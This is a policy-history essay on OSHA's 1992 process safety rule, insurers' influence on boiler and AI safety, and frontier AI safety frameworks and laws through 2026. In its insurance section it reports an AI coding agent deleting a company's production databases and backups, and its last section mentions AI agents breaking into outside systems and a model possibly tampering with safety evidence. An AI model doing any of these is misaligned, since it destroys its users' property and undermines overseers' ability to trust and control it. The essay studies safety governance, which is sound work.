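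The explosion at ARCO Chemical's Channelview plant happened on July 5, twelve days before the proposal appeared. An OSHA official told the journal that the explosion had nothing to do with the timing. This is plausible, because a rule of this kind takes longer than twelve days to write.

The preamble cites Bhopal and Phillips among the accidents that showed the need for a rule. Both happened before the proposal, so both count as trigger accidents. Channelview was also cited and also happened before the proposal, but OSHA had already made its case for a rule by then, so the accident can only have strengthened that case. The preamble also cites an explosion at an IMC plant in May 1991, which happened after the proposal and so could not have prompted it.

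### Congress orders the rule

On November 15, 1990, four months after the proposal, the Clean Air Act Amendments became law. Section 304 required OSHA to issue a process safety standard within a year and listed 14 things the standard had to contain, most of which were already in the proposal. The final rule also has 14 elements, but the matching number is a coincidence, because Congress listed several parts of the hazard analysis separately and did not mention hot work permits, which OSHA had proposed.

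The law added a duty to consult employees and their representatives. Unions had asked for a representative on every hazard analysis team, and many companies had replied that team members should be chosen for their expertise. OSHA required a written plan for consultation, open access to the results and at least one employee on each team who knew the process, but it did not reserve a place for a union representative.

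The law also helped OSHA answer the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews regulations. In September 1990, OMB had objected that the benefits were uncertain, that the costs might be higher than estimated and that small firms would suffer. It suggested letting each company use its hazard analysis to decide which of the other duties it needed. OSHA replied that Congress had not left it that choice. It also pointed to commenters who had said that the duties depended on each other, and a company that dropped management of change would have no way of knowing when its hazard analysis had gone out of date.

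OMB suggested that the rule expire after five years unless it had significantly reduced accidents. OSHA objected that parts of the rule would not apply for five years, so it might lapse before it was fully in force. It also saw nothing in the record to justify an expiry date. These objections to the five-year limit were reasonable, but an expiry date would have forced someone to measure the results. OSHA offered no substitute, saying only that it might change the rule if a later study gave it cause.

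The final rule appeared on February 24, 1992, three months after Congress's deadline and more than seven years after Bhopal. Most of it took effect on May 26, 1992. Employers had to complete hazard analyses in stages, starting with the processes that most needed them. A quarter were due by May 26, 1994, half by the same date in 1995, three quarters by 1996 and all by 1997. Small plants got no exemption, because the damage a chemical can do depends on the quantity present, not on how many people the company employs.

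On the five dates, PSM looks like this:

| Date | Process safety management in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| First workable form | Undated; companies used many of the parts before 1984 |
| First regular use | Second half of the 1980s, and incomplete even in 1992 |
| Published industry guide | By 1990 (Chemical Manufacturers Association, ORC and API) |
| Legal requirement | November 15, 1990 (statute); February 24, 1992 (rule) |
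| Compliance deadline | May 26, 1992, for most duties; May 26, 1997, for the last hazard analyses |

### How much of it was already industry practice

OSHA wrote that no consensus standard for process safety management existed, meaning a formal one, but it had many other documents to draw on. ORC had recommended the central idea of regulating how companies manage their processes. OSHA drew its list of covered chemicals from state laws in New Jersey and Delaware, a European directive, the World Bank, the National Fire Protection Association, API and ORC, among other sources, and at least one of these sources had already listed each chemical.

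OSHA had proposed special treatment for processes started before 1980, whose original technical records might be missing. For this provision, the final rule dropped the date and used API's wording, which lets any company reconstruct records that no longer exist. A witness from Oryx Energy, an oil company, testified that the proposed rule and API's practice were similar and that both would make workplaces safer.

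The rule copied the industry's guides but required a good deal more than most of the industry practiced. Oil & Gas Journal reported in 1990 that many processing plants already followed many of the proposed practices. OSHA estimated that no affected industry fully complied, although compliance with some provisions was above 75% at some establishments. Larger firms generally complied more than smaller ones, but in many industries the difference was small. The rule covered almost 25,000 establishments, and OSHA expected them to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on things they were not yet doing.

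That may be why so few companies opposed the proposal. OSHA received more than 175 comments, and the preamble quotes praise from Amoco, BP and the trade associations. ARCO Chemical, which had just lost 17 people at Channelview, strongly endorsed it. Companies that already had such a program had little to lose from a law that made their competitors start one, though this motive is a guess, and none of them stated it.

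### What OSHA expected it to cost and save

OSHA first estimated the cost at $638 million a year. After commenters said this was too low, it raised the figure to $863.5 million a year for the first five years in one part of the preamble and $888.7 million in another, without explaining the difference. In the larger estimate, hazard analyses account for 53% of the cost and management of change for 20%.

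| Per year | Years 1 to 5 | Years 6 to 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct cost | $888.7 million | $405.8 million |
| Savings to companies | $719.9 million | $1.44 billion |
| Deaths avoided | 132 | 264 |
| Injuries and illnesses avoided | 767 | 1,534 |

The savings were expected to come from better productivity, less damage, fewer interruptions and lower staff turnover. From the sixth year, companies would gain about $1 billion a year more than they spent, even without counting the lives saved. If so, it is odd that so few had already made the changes. OSHA argued that markets underprovide safety because people lack information about risk, workers cannot easily change jobs and others bear part of the cost of accidents. It added that workers' compensation premiums did not reflect the risk at a particular workplace. This explains why a company might spend too little on protecting its workers,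 but does much less to explain why it would pass up cheaper repairs and steadier output.

The case for the rule holds even without those savings, at a direct cost of about $6.7 million per death avoided in the first five years and about $1.5 million in the next five. It depends far more on OSHA's estimate of the deaths avoided, so the source of that estimate matters.

OSHA's baseline was 330 deaths a year in major accidents involving hazardous materials between 1983 and 1990, a figure it reached by adjusting its own database. The four American accidents of 1989 to 1991 singled out in the preamble killed 51 people in about 20 months, while the baseline implies about 550 deaths over that period. Either little-known accidents caused about nine in ten of the deaths, or the baseline is too high.

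OSHA then assumed that the rule would prevent 40% of these deaths at first and 80% after five years. To support the 80%, it cited Air Products, whose figures suggested a 97.5% reduction, and a consultant who reported improvements of nearly 75% in the safety programs of firms committed to a long-term effort. A power plant project that OMB had cited achieved only 56%. OSHA argued that this plant was less dangerous and its program less complete, and that it was "not unreasonable" to add about 25 points for a comprehensive rule with the force of law. ORC agreed with the 80%, but it had already recommended the approach. All of this evidence came from organizations that had chosen to improve, and OSHA applied it to thousands of plants that had made no such choice.

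### The EPA's companion rule

The 1990 law also required the EPA to issue a rule by November 1993 to protect people outside the plants. The EPA published its list of chemicals in January 1994 and the rule, called the Risk Management Program, in June 1996. Plants had three more years to comply.

The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to cut the program back, describes three groups of plants, sorted by the threat they pose to the neighborhood. Plants in the strictest group must run a prevention program that the EPA calls "fundamentally identical" to OSHA's. Every covered plant must also estimate its worst-case release, review its accident history, coordinate with local emergency services and send the EPA a summary of its plan.

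That last duty is useful for research because the EPA can count both the accidents and the plants. OSHA's rule provides no register from which to calculate an accident rate. OSHA had considered making plants notify it that they were covered, but decided against it because companies already reported similar information to the EPA.

### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers starting up a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a stack that opened to the air, and the vapor exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The refinery had been subject to OSHA's process safety management rule for almost 13 years.

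The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies, found failures in all three elements that a change of pump would involve. The tower's level instrument misled the operators, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off. BP's hazard analyses had not dealt adequately with overfilling. BP had also let contractors use trailers close to the unit without completing its own review of that change, and the people who died were in or near the trailers. The Board also criticized OSHA for carrying out too few of the thorough inspections needed to enforce a rule about management systems. OSHA fined BP more than $21 million.

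Texas City shows that a large company with trained engineers and all the required documents could still fail to carry out the duties those documents described. Without inspections, the rule probably has even less effect at smaller plants with fewer specialists. The accident does not disprove OSHA's forecast, which still left 66 deaths a year with the rule at full effect.

### The revisions since 2013

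In April 2013 a fertilizer depot exploded in West, Texas, killing 15 people. On August 1 President Obama signed an executive order that told OSHA to identify what needed modernizing in its process safety management rule. According to OSHA's page *Process Safety Management Rulemaking*, the agency asked for information that December, convened a panel on small businesses in August 2016 and held a public meeting in October 2022. It has not proposed a new rule. In September 2025 it moved the project to its list of long-term actions, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). The government issued a newer agenda on July 3, 2026, according to Johnson's *New Regulatory Agenda Updates OSHA Standards Action* (2026). The project is still on the long-term list, which means that OSHA expects no step within twelve months, according to Orr & Reno's *OSHA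 Regulatory Agenda 2026*. OSHA has now spent 13 years on the update, compared with the little over seven years it needed after Bhopal to write the original rule.

The EPA has issued several revisions, alternately adding and removing requirements. In January 2017 it added duties, including analyses of safer technology and, in some circumstances, outside audits. In December 2019, under the next administration, it withdrew most of them. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* notes that this happened before the main new duties took effect, so plants never had to carry them out. In March 2024 the EPA restored and extended them, with most deadlines on May 10, 2027. On February 24, 2026, it proposed to remove or weaken most of them again.

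Under the EPA's 2026 proposal, only new processes would need an analysis of safer technology. Third-party audits would either end or apply only to plants with at least two accidents in five years. The EPA expects these changes to save companies about $235 million to $240 million a year. It also wants to bring its program back into line with OSHA's standard, which dates from 1992 and which OSHA has been trying to modernize since 2013.

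Bennett-Steele (2026), in *Drummond praises EPA proposal to roll back Biden-era rule*, reported that Oklahoma's attorney general welcomed the proposal and called the 2024 version "an egregious overreach", while the environmental law group Earthjustice said the EPA was "going backward on safety". In August the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that it expected the final rule later in the year. Until the EPA issues it, plants have to prepare for a May 2027 deadline that may never apply.

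### Whether the rule reduced accidents

OSHA's page describes its standard as effective in improving process safety, though major incidents have continued. The page gives no figures. The EPA made a similar claim about its own rule in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017).

The best available numbers are in the EPA's 2026 proposal. Plants in the EPA's program had 147 reportable accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023. The number of registered plants also fell, from 12,396 to 11,510, so the accident rate fell by about 41%, from about 11.9 per 1,000 plants to 7.0. Because so much of the EPA's program duplicates OSHA's, these numbers are some evidence about both programs.

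The fall in accidents in the EPA's figures is weak evidence about the 1992 rule. The series starts 22 years after OSHA issued the rule and 17 years after the last deadline for hazard analyses, so it cannot show what happened when plants first had to comply. OSHA did not change its rule between 2014 and 2023, and most of the EPA's 2017 additions never applied. Something else may therefore have caused much of the fall, such as newer equipment, the closing of old plants or lower output during the pandemic. The rule could also have kept reducing accidents as companies got better at following it, but the EPA's figures cannot separate these explanations. They also count a small release and a disaster as one accident each.

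The EPA has drawn different conclusions from the accident record. EPA (2024) justified new duties by saying that serious accidents "continue to occur". Two years later, the agency cited the decline in accidents as a sign that many plants already had successful programs, and said it lacked specific data showing that the newer duties would prevent accidents. Accidents can continue while their number falls, so both statements about them can be true, but neither shows what would have happened without the rule.

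Because the deadlines for hazard analyses were staged from 1994 to 1997, researchers could have compared accidents in processes that had been analyzed with accidents in those still waiting. The comparison would have been biased, because employers had to start with the processes most in need of analysis, and there might have been too few serious accidents to show a difference.

New Jersey has long had its own rules on safer technology. In 2019 the EPA reported that places with such rules did not have lower accident rates than the country as a whole, and cited this as a reason to drop its own requirement. By 2022 it had decided that New Jersey's record could not show whether such rules reduce accidents, because the industries concerned had only zero to two accidents a year there.

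## What insurers have required of boilers, plants, airlines and AI developers

OSHA regulated process safety partly because workers' compensation premiums did not reflect the risk at a particular workplace. If they had, a company with a dangerous plant would have paid more every year until it fixed the plant. Insurers have put this kind of pressure on some industries, and many people hope they will do the same to AI developers.

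### How an insurer can set a practice

Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone with cover bears less of the cost of an accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance improves safety only if the insurer's precautions outweigh this effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer, but his article covers the failures as well as the successes.

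An insurer can inspect a customer before selling cover and make repairs a condition of the policy. It can charge careful customers less, or exclude a type of loss and leave the customer to bear it. It can also refuse cover, which may force the customer to change its practices or close.

Inspection and pricing work best together. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 500 chance each year of an explosion costing $200 million. Its expected loss is $400,000 a year, so its premium must be at least that much. A better relief system would cost $100,000 a year and halve the risk. If the insurer verifies the system, it can cut the premium by up to $200,000, leaving the plant up to $100,000 a year better off. Without inspections, the insurer cannot tell this plant from its neighbors and charges them all the same, so installing the system leaves the plant $100,000 a year worse off.

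American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear power plants, employs its own nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts each premium based on the findings. Car insurers tested how well cars protect people in crashes long before the federal road safety agency did, and lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

Insurers have also sometimes failed to make their customers safer. A liability insurer pays only when a claim succeeds, so it can save money by making its customers harder to sue. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who buried damning information. Competition can also discourage insurers from paying for prevention, because a rival can then offer the safer customer a lower premium. In the pollution insurance studies that Trout reviews, cover seems to have reduced catastrophes such as oil spills, but it did little to reduce small, frequent releases and may have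 increased them.

### Steam boilers

In the 1850s a steam boiler exploded in the United States about once every four days, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, a company history. Many factory owners regarded explosions as acts of God and expected to lose a worker or two. In 1865 the boilers of the steamer Sultana exploded on the Mississippi. Munich Re puts the deaths at over 1,800, while ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* has more than 1,500. (ASME is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.)

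Members of the Polytechnic Club, a discussion group, had been debating whether to combine insurance with inspection. Insurance would give the owner a reason to let an inspector in, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect well because it would pay for accidents caused by defects its inspector missed. In 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company on this principle.

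In January 1871, Hartford Steam Boiler's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, according to a report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). Of these, 163 were dangerous, or about 16 for every 100 boilers. The dangerous defects included 25 fractures and 14 burned plates.

Explosions did not become rarer over the next two decades. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reports that the company counted 170 in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. ASME gives 159 for the same year. The boiler handbook *Steam* records 198 in 1887 and a ten-year average of about the same number. The annual count had roughly doubled from an average of about 90 a year in the 1850s. The increase doesn't show that inspection failed, because the industrializing country had far more boilers by then and the later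 counts were probably more complete. A fair test would compare explosion rates for boilers the company inspected with rates for the rest.

The company's effect on standards is clearer. According to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, it developed its Hartford Standards in 1888, and the boiler manufacturers' association adopted them under another name. A manufacturer could then build to the insurer's specification without dealing with the insurer.

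The law came much later. On March 10, 1905, an old backup boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. ASME writes that no state had a legal code for boilers before then, and that the disaster prompted Massachusetts to set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules. The board published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. Brockton probably counts as a trigger accident, although the evidence is ASME's later account rather than a statement by Massachusetts officials.

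In 1911 ASME's president, who also ran a boiler company, proposed a national code. ASME gave the job to a committee under John Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts board, and published the first edition in 1915. States later adopted it. Hartford Steam Boiler was one of the original contributors to the code, according to Operations Engineer's *HSB honoured by ASME for 100 years of boiler safety* (2014).

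Hartford Steam Boiler meets the test for crediting an insurer because its inspection reports and standards both predate the legal requirement. But the Massachusetts rules came 42 years after the company's founding, and insurance reached only the owners who chose to buy it.

### Airlines and chemical plants

There is much less evidence of insurers' involvement in the four practices. The FAA named no insurers among the commenters in its TCAS and CRM rules, and Kletz's and Crawley's accounts of HAZOP do not mention them. OSHA's complaint about premiums suggests that insurers had not done much for process safety either.

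The FAA's and OSHA's rule records are weak evidence about how much insurers influenced airlines and plants. Insurers act through private contracts and have little reason to comment on a proposed rule, so their influence could have been large and left no trace in those records. The records do show that the regulators did not rely on insurers' experience as a main argument for acting.

Factory mutuals, which are insurers owned by the manufacturers they cover, have long sent engineers to survey plants for fire risks. Trout finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals, because the policyholders own the company and gain directly when losses fall. Surveyors could well have asked chemical plants for hazard studies or better relief valves, but it is unclear whether they did so often enough to spread HAZOP or PSM. The insurers' survey reports and policy conditions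 would be the place to look.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, audits the safety management of its members. An underwriter could reasonably use the result, but only underwriters' pricing records could show whether passing the audit lowers an airline's premium. The audit began in the early 2000s, after the US deadlines for TCAS and CRM training, so it cannot have helped to spread either in the United States.

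### How insurers were treating AI in late 2026

Most business policies do not mention AI, so an insurer and its customer may disagree about whether an AI loss is covered. The industry calls this silent cover. It accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risks, according to the broker Aon, cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report. Older policies still cover many AI losses. For example, ordinary product liability insurance may cover a self-driving car crash, the law firm Jones Day noted in April 2026.

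Insurers have begun to withdraw some of this cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard policy language that much of the US market uses, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI from a general liability policy. Insurers often read that phrase widely, so the exclusion may apply even when AI is not the only cause of a loss, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. W. R. Berkley went further with what it called an absolute exclusion, which applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

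By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing only gives the insurer permission to use the wording, so the total doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. For example, AIG, one of the largest US insurers, told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, as aicentral reported in *The coverage gap*.

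How AI losses fare depends on the type of policy:

| Policy | What it normally covers | Treatment of AI in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General liability | Injury, property damage, advertising claims | Silent, or optional exclusions since January |
| Directors and officers; errors and omissions | Lawsuits over management decisions; faulty services | Some insurers have sought absolute exclusions |
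| Cyber | Security breaches, fraudulent transfers | Leading insurers confirm cover, often with low limits |
| Specialist AI | Model errors and resulting claims | Covered, up to modest limits |

Cyber insurance can still fail to cover accidents caused by AI agents. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted a software company's production databases and backups in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) notes that the agent used valid credentials, while cyber policies usually assume an unauthorized intruder.

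Exclusions do little to spread safety practices. Hartford Steam Boiler inspected boilers and told owners what was wrong with them, so a careful owner had something to gain. An exclusion for every use of AI applies equally to companies with good safeguards and companies with none. It may make some companies more cautious, but it gives them no guidance on what to do. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected for other reasons, telling leading insurers in a letter that exclusions would be a "backward step" that increased uncertainty and disputes, and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

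### Specialist cover and its conditions

Specialist AI policies come closer to the boiler model. Insurers often base them on simulations of how likely a system is to make errors, in effect auditing the technology. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) reports that underwriters now ask for model evaluation results, records of bias tests, and procedures for human review. A company's answers may become binding promises, so if it tells the insurer that a person checks every decision and nobody does, the insurer may refuse to pay. Companies therefore have reason to do what they say, but also to promise as little as possible.

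Some of these policies would not suit a frontier developer. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has conceded that developers cannot fully control a given output. It would also be hard to explain an output completely.

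The amounts of cover are also small. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for model errors, a thirtieth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement. The settlement was for a different kind of loss, but it shows the scale of the claims. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not pay the whole settlement. George Lewin-Smith, the chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that no such cover exists.

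Anthropic made a similar point in its 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. It warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies list many risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but underwriters largely agree with this warning.

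The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, identifies three main obstacles to insuring generative AI: the worst possible loss is very large, the average loss may be large too, and the customer knows much more about the system than the insurer does. Brokers also say that the losses could all come at once. Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 simultaneous claims from a fault in one widely used model. Boiler insurers could use the premiums from sound boilers to pay for the one that burst, because one explosion did not make others more likely the same day.

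### Could insurers lead on AI?

Trout's case for insurers begins with why developers might spend too little on safety. Competitors can copy one company's safety research, so the company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Developers are also racing for customers. A serious accident at one would damage the reputation of all, but each would bear only its own share of the damage. Startup founders also tend to be overconfident. An insurer that would have to pay for a catastrophe has good reason to consider the risk of one.

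He doesn't expect this to happen without a law. If Congress required many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover each for all kinds of harm, he predicts that insurers would compete on price, do little to assess the risk beforehand and learn about it from claims. He recommends requiring a few major developers to buy very large cover for catastrophes only, ideally from one specialized mutual insurer that they would own together. With so much at stake, the insurer would have to assess the risk before any claims came in. It could also share safety information among competitors without breaking antitrust law.

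Insurers lack a loss history for AI, but Trout argues that they can instead model how accidents happen, as they do for hurricanes and nuclear plants. This works fairly well for dangers that people have already identified, but it worked badly for terrorism before September 11, 2001, and for business interruption in the pandemic, because insurers had not priced those events at all. Some of the AI accidents that worry experts most may also go unpriced. Early nuclear plants could not get insurance until the government intervened.

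Trout thinks that even willing insurers would charge more than 10% of the policy limit each year for catastrophic AI cover, whereas ordinary cover for technology companies' errors costs 0.3% to 3%. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Anything above that would fall on the developer, the victims or the government. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with this problem for nuclear power by capping operators' liability at the insurance available, but Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that such a cap does not limit the harm itself.

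Insurers have less influence over developers that insure themselves. Some developers have considered setting aside investors' money for claims, according to Econofact, and the largest can use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive has little reason to challenge the parent's engineers. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars in assets can also pay for most accidents themselves, so they have little to fear from being refused cover. Trout would bar developers from using captives to meet an insurance requirement, but that requirement would need a law. Hartford Steam Boiler found customers without a law, but insurers could probably lead on preventing AI catastrophes only after a legislature had made developers buy cover.

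### Voluntary standards in negligence law

A voluntary standard can also acquire legal force through the courts. Under US negligence law, someone who causes harm by failing to take reasonable care can be liable for the damage. Courts look at what an industry usually does, but they do not have to accept it as reasonable. In 1932 a court found a tugboat's owner at fault because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. The judge, Learned Hand, later turned this reasoning into a formula:

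a precaution is required if its cost < probability of the harm × size of the loss

If a radio costs $100 a year and prevents a 1% yearly chance of losing a $50,000 cargo, the expected saving is $500 a year. Leaving it out is therefore negligent, no matter how many other owners do the same.

Kierans and colleagues argue that published frameworks for managing AI risk could therefore carry legal weight without any statute. For example, a developer that skipped a test recommended in the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have to explain why the test was unreasonable. Following the framework would help the developer's defense but would not guarantee that it succeeded. The argument is plausible, but a radio was cheap and proven, and a court would find it much harder to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that an AI safeguard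 might prevent.

Negligence law also affects which safety standards insurers favor. Trout writes that courts in practice mostly compare a defendant's conduct with industry best practice. An insurer therefore gains when every customer meets the existing standard, but a stricter standard could make all its customers easier to sue. Under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, the insurer would gain from any precaution that costs less than it saves. Trout wants strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophic AI accidents. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends it for some AI harms, along with compulsory insurance for certain uses.

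## Safety frameworks at AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Frontier safety frameworks gained legal force through legislatures, unlike the voluntary standard in the tugboat case, which gained it through the courts. Anthropic voluntarily published the first framework on September 19, 2023. On September 29, 2025, California's governor signed a law requiring large developers to publish and follow such a framework.

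### How a framework works

Because a framework ties its safeguards to capability thresholds, it also needs a way to tell when a model has reached one. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has four thresholds. Two concern help with making chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI systems trusted with enough access to commit serious sabotage. The fourth is for automated research and development (R&D), and Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met this threshold.

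Anthropic worries about automated R&D because AI that speeds up AI research could bring on the other dangers before anyone is ready for them. It counts the threshold as met in either of two cases:

1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
2. AI progress accelerates dramatically. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that progress will go on to accelerate further.

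Twice the rate means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

year at twice the rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that a company whose researchers get twice as much done has not necessarily doubled its progress in this sense. In July it settled another doubtful case, in which progress would have slowed to half its old pace but AI tools exactly made up the difference. AI would be doubling the pace, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because nothing suggests that progress is about to accelerate out of control. This reading fits the purpose of the threshold but makes it harder to reach.

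No standard test shows when the pace of AI progress has doubled. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the question with access to Anthropic's staff and unreleased test results. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Because that range includes the threshold of 2, METR could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it, even with this much access.

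People who had seen the evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9, stating that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the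 first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

The policy then calls for safeguards, which come in two versions:

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the whole industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse or theft of the model | Run ambitious security research projects, and get better at finding ways around its own filters than the outsiders it pays to look for them | A strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe |
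| Insiders | Log all critical development work centrally and use AI to search the logs for worrying behavior | A strong argument that even malicious employees with full access could not do so, with controls that bind the chief executive too |
| The model's own goals | Test Claude's behavior systematically, partly by examining its inner workings | A strong argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, allowing for the chance that AI has tampered with the evidence |

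The plan is a list of projects that Anthropic can finish without showing that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed one on October 6, almost three months early. The project produced an automated system for finding ways around Anthropic's biological weapons filters, and the company compared that system with its public bug bounties. The industry recommendations ask for proof of safety, which Anthropic does not promise to provide on its own. Anthropic expects the recommendations to require security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from RAND, a research organization.

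Some duties also depend on the particular model. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the public version leaves out important information and the report covers a model that has crossed the automated R&D threshold. Anthropic says its research as a whole has met the threshold, but no current model has. Read literally, the policy may therefore not yet require the review, although Anthropic had already invited METR to do one.

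### From company policy to law

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need stricter protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher ones mostly undefined, hoping to define them when it knew more. It first applied the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when it added filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

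OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. In the post announcing the latest rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) claims that both adopted similar frameworks "within a few months". That is true of OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company set its own thresholds, and the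 agreement included no penalties for companies that broke their promises.

The European Union made some of this binding. Since August 2, 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must write a framework, send it to the European Commission's AI Office and report on each model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, though developers still propose what level of risk is acceptable. It can demand information, test models, order a company to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover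 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any significant change. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law lists topics a framework must address, such as thresholds, safeguards, security and the use of outside evaluators. The developer decides what to write under each, so a company can comply by following a weak framework.

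New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to a summary of an article by Tam, in *United States*. These audits can catch a developer that ignores its obligations, but they won't catch much if the obligations are vague.

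On the five dates, the framework looks like this:

| Date | Frontier safety framework |
| --- | --- |
| First workable form | September 19, 2023 (Anthropic) |
| First regular use | From 2024, when Anthropic tested new models under its policy; stricter safeguards first applied in May 2025 |
| Published industry guide | May 2024 (Seoul commitments); July 2025 (EU code) |
| Legal requirement | September 29, 2025 (SB 53) |
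| Compliance deadline | January 1, 2026, in California; January 1, 2027, in New York |

The EU AI Act became law in 2024, before California's SB 53, but the commitment to write a safety framework is in the Act's code of practice, which developers may decline to sign.

### How standard the practice is

Most leading developers now have a framework, but their thresholds differ. OpenAI has High and Critical levels for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at the Critical level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On September 1, 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at that level. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, although both companies' agents broke into outside systems in 2026. A model could therefore trigger OpenAI's strictest safeguards without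 there being any cyberattack threshold for it to reach at Anthropic.

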